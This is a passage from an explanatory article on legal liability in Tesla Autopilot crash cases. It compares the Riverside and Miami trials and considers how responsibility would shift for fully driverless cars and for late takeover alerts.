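In 2023 a jury in Riverside, California, cleared Tesla over a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. According to Fortune (2023), the survivors' lawyers argued that a manufacturing defect made the car swerve while on Autopilot. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had turned Autopilot on.

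In Miami, both sides agreed that part of Autopilot was active as the car approached the junction. The plaintiffs also did not need to prove a malfunction, because they argued that the design allowed and encouraged misuse. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* emphasises another difference, that the Miami victims were third parties. They had not chosen to ride in a Tesla or rely on Autopilot.

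Thadani and Siddiqui reported that by August 2025 Tesla had won two Autopilot trials and settled at least four other cases before trial. Schreiber was then preparing for a California trial over the death of a 15-year-old boy and planned to ask for more than $1 billion.

### When no human is supervising

Tesla's defence depended on McGee's duty to watch the road. If he had instead been a passenger in a driverless taxi that made the same mistake while he looked for his phone, neither his inattention nor any warning to stay alert would have mattered. A taxi company found entirely responsible would owe the full $129 million in compensatory damages, rather than Tesla's $42.6 million share.

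The injured people would still have to prove that the car was defective or that the company had operated it carelessly. The company could blame someone else, such as a driver who pulled out in front of the taxi. But it would be much harder to argue that no available technology could make a car stop at a junction, because that would be a good reason not to put the car on the road without a driver.

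A driverless car might also cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. That would help the company show that its design was reasonable overall, but it would not necessarily excuse a particular crash, just as a hospital with an excellent survival rate can still be liable for a careless operation.

Liability is harder to divide when a car drives itself but may alert a human to take over. The human can be at fault only if the alert leaves enough time to respond. Autopilot's final alert came 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 150 feet from the Tahoe. If the system had allowed McGee to stop watching the road, a jury would probably have found that alert too late.
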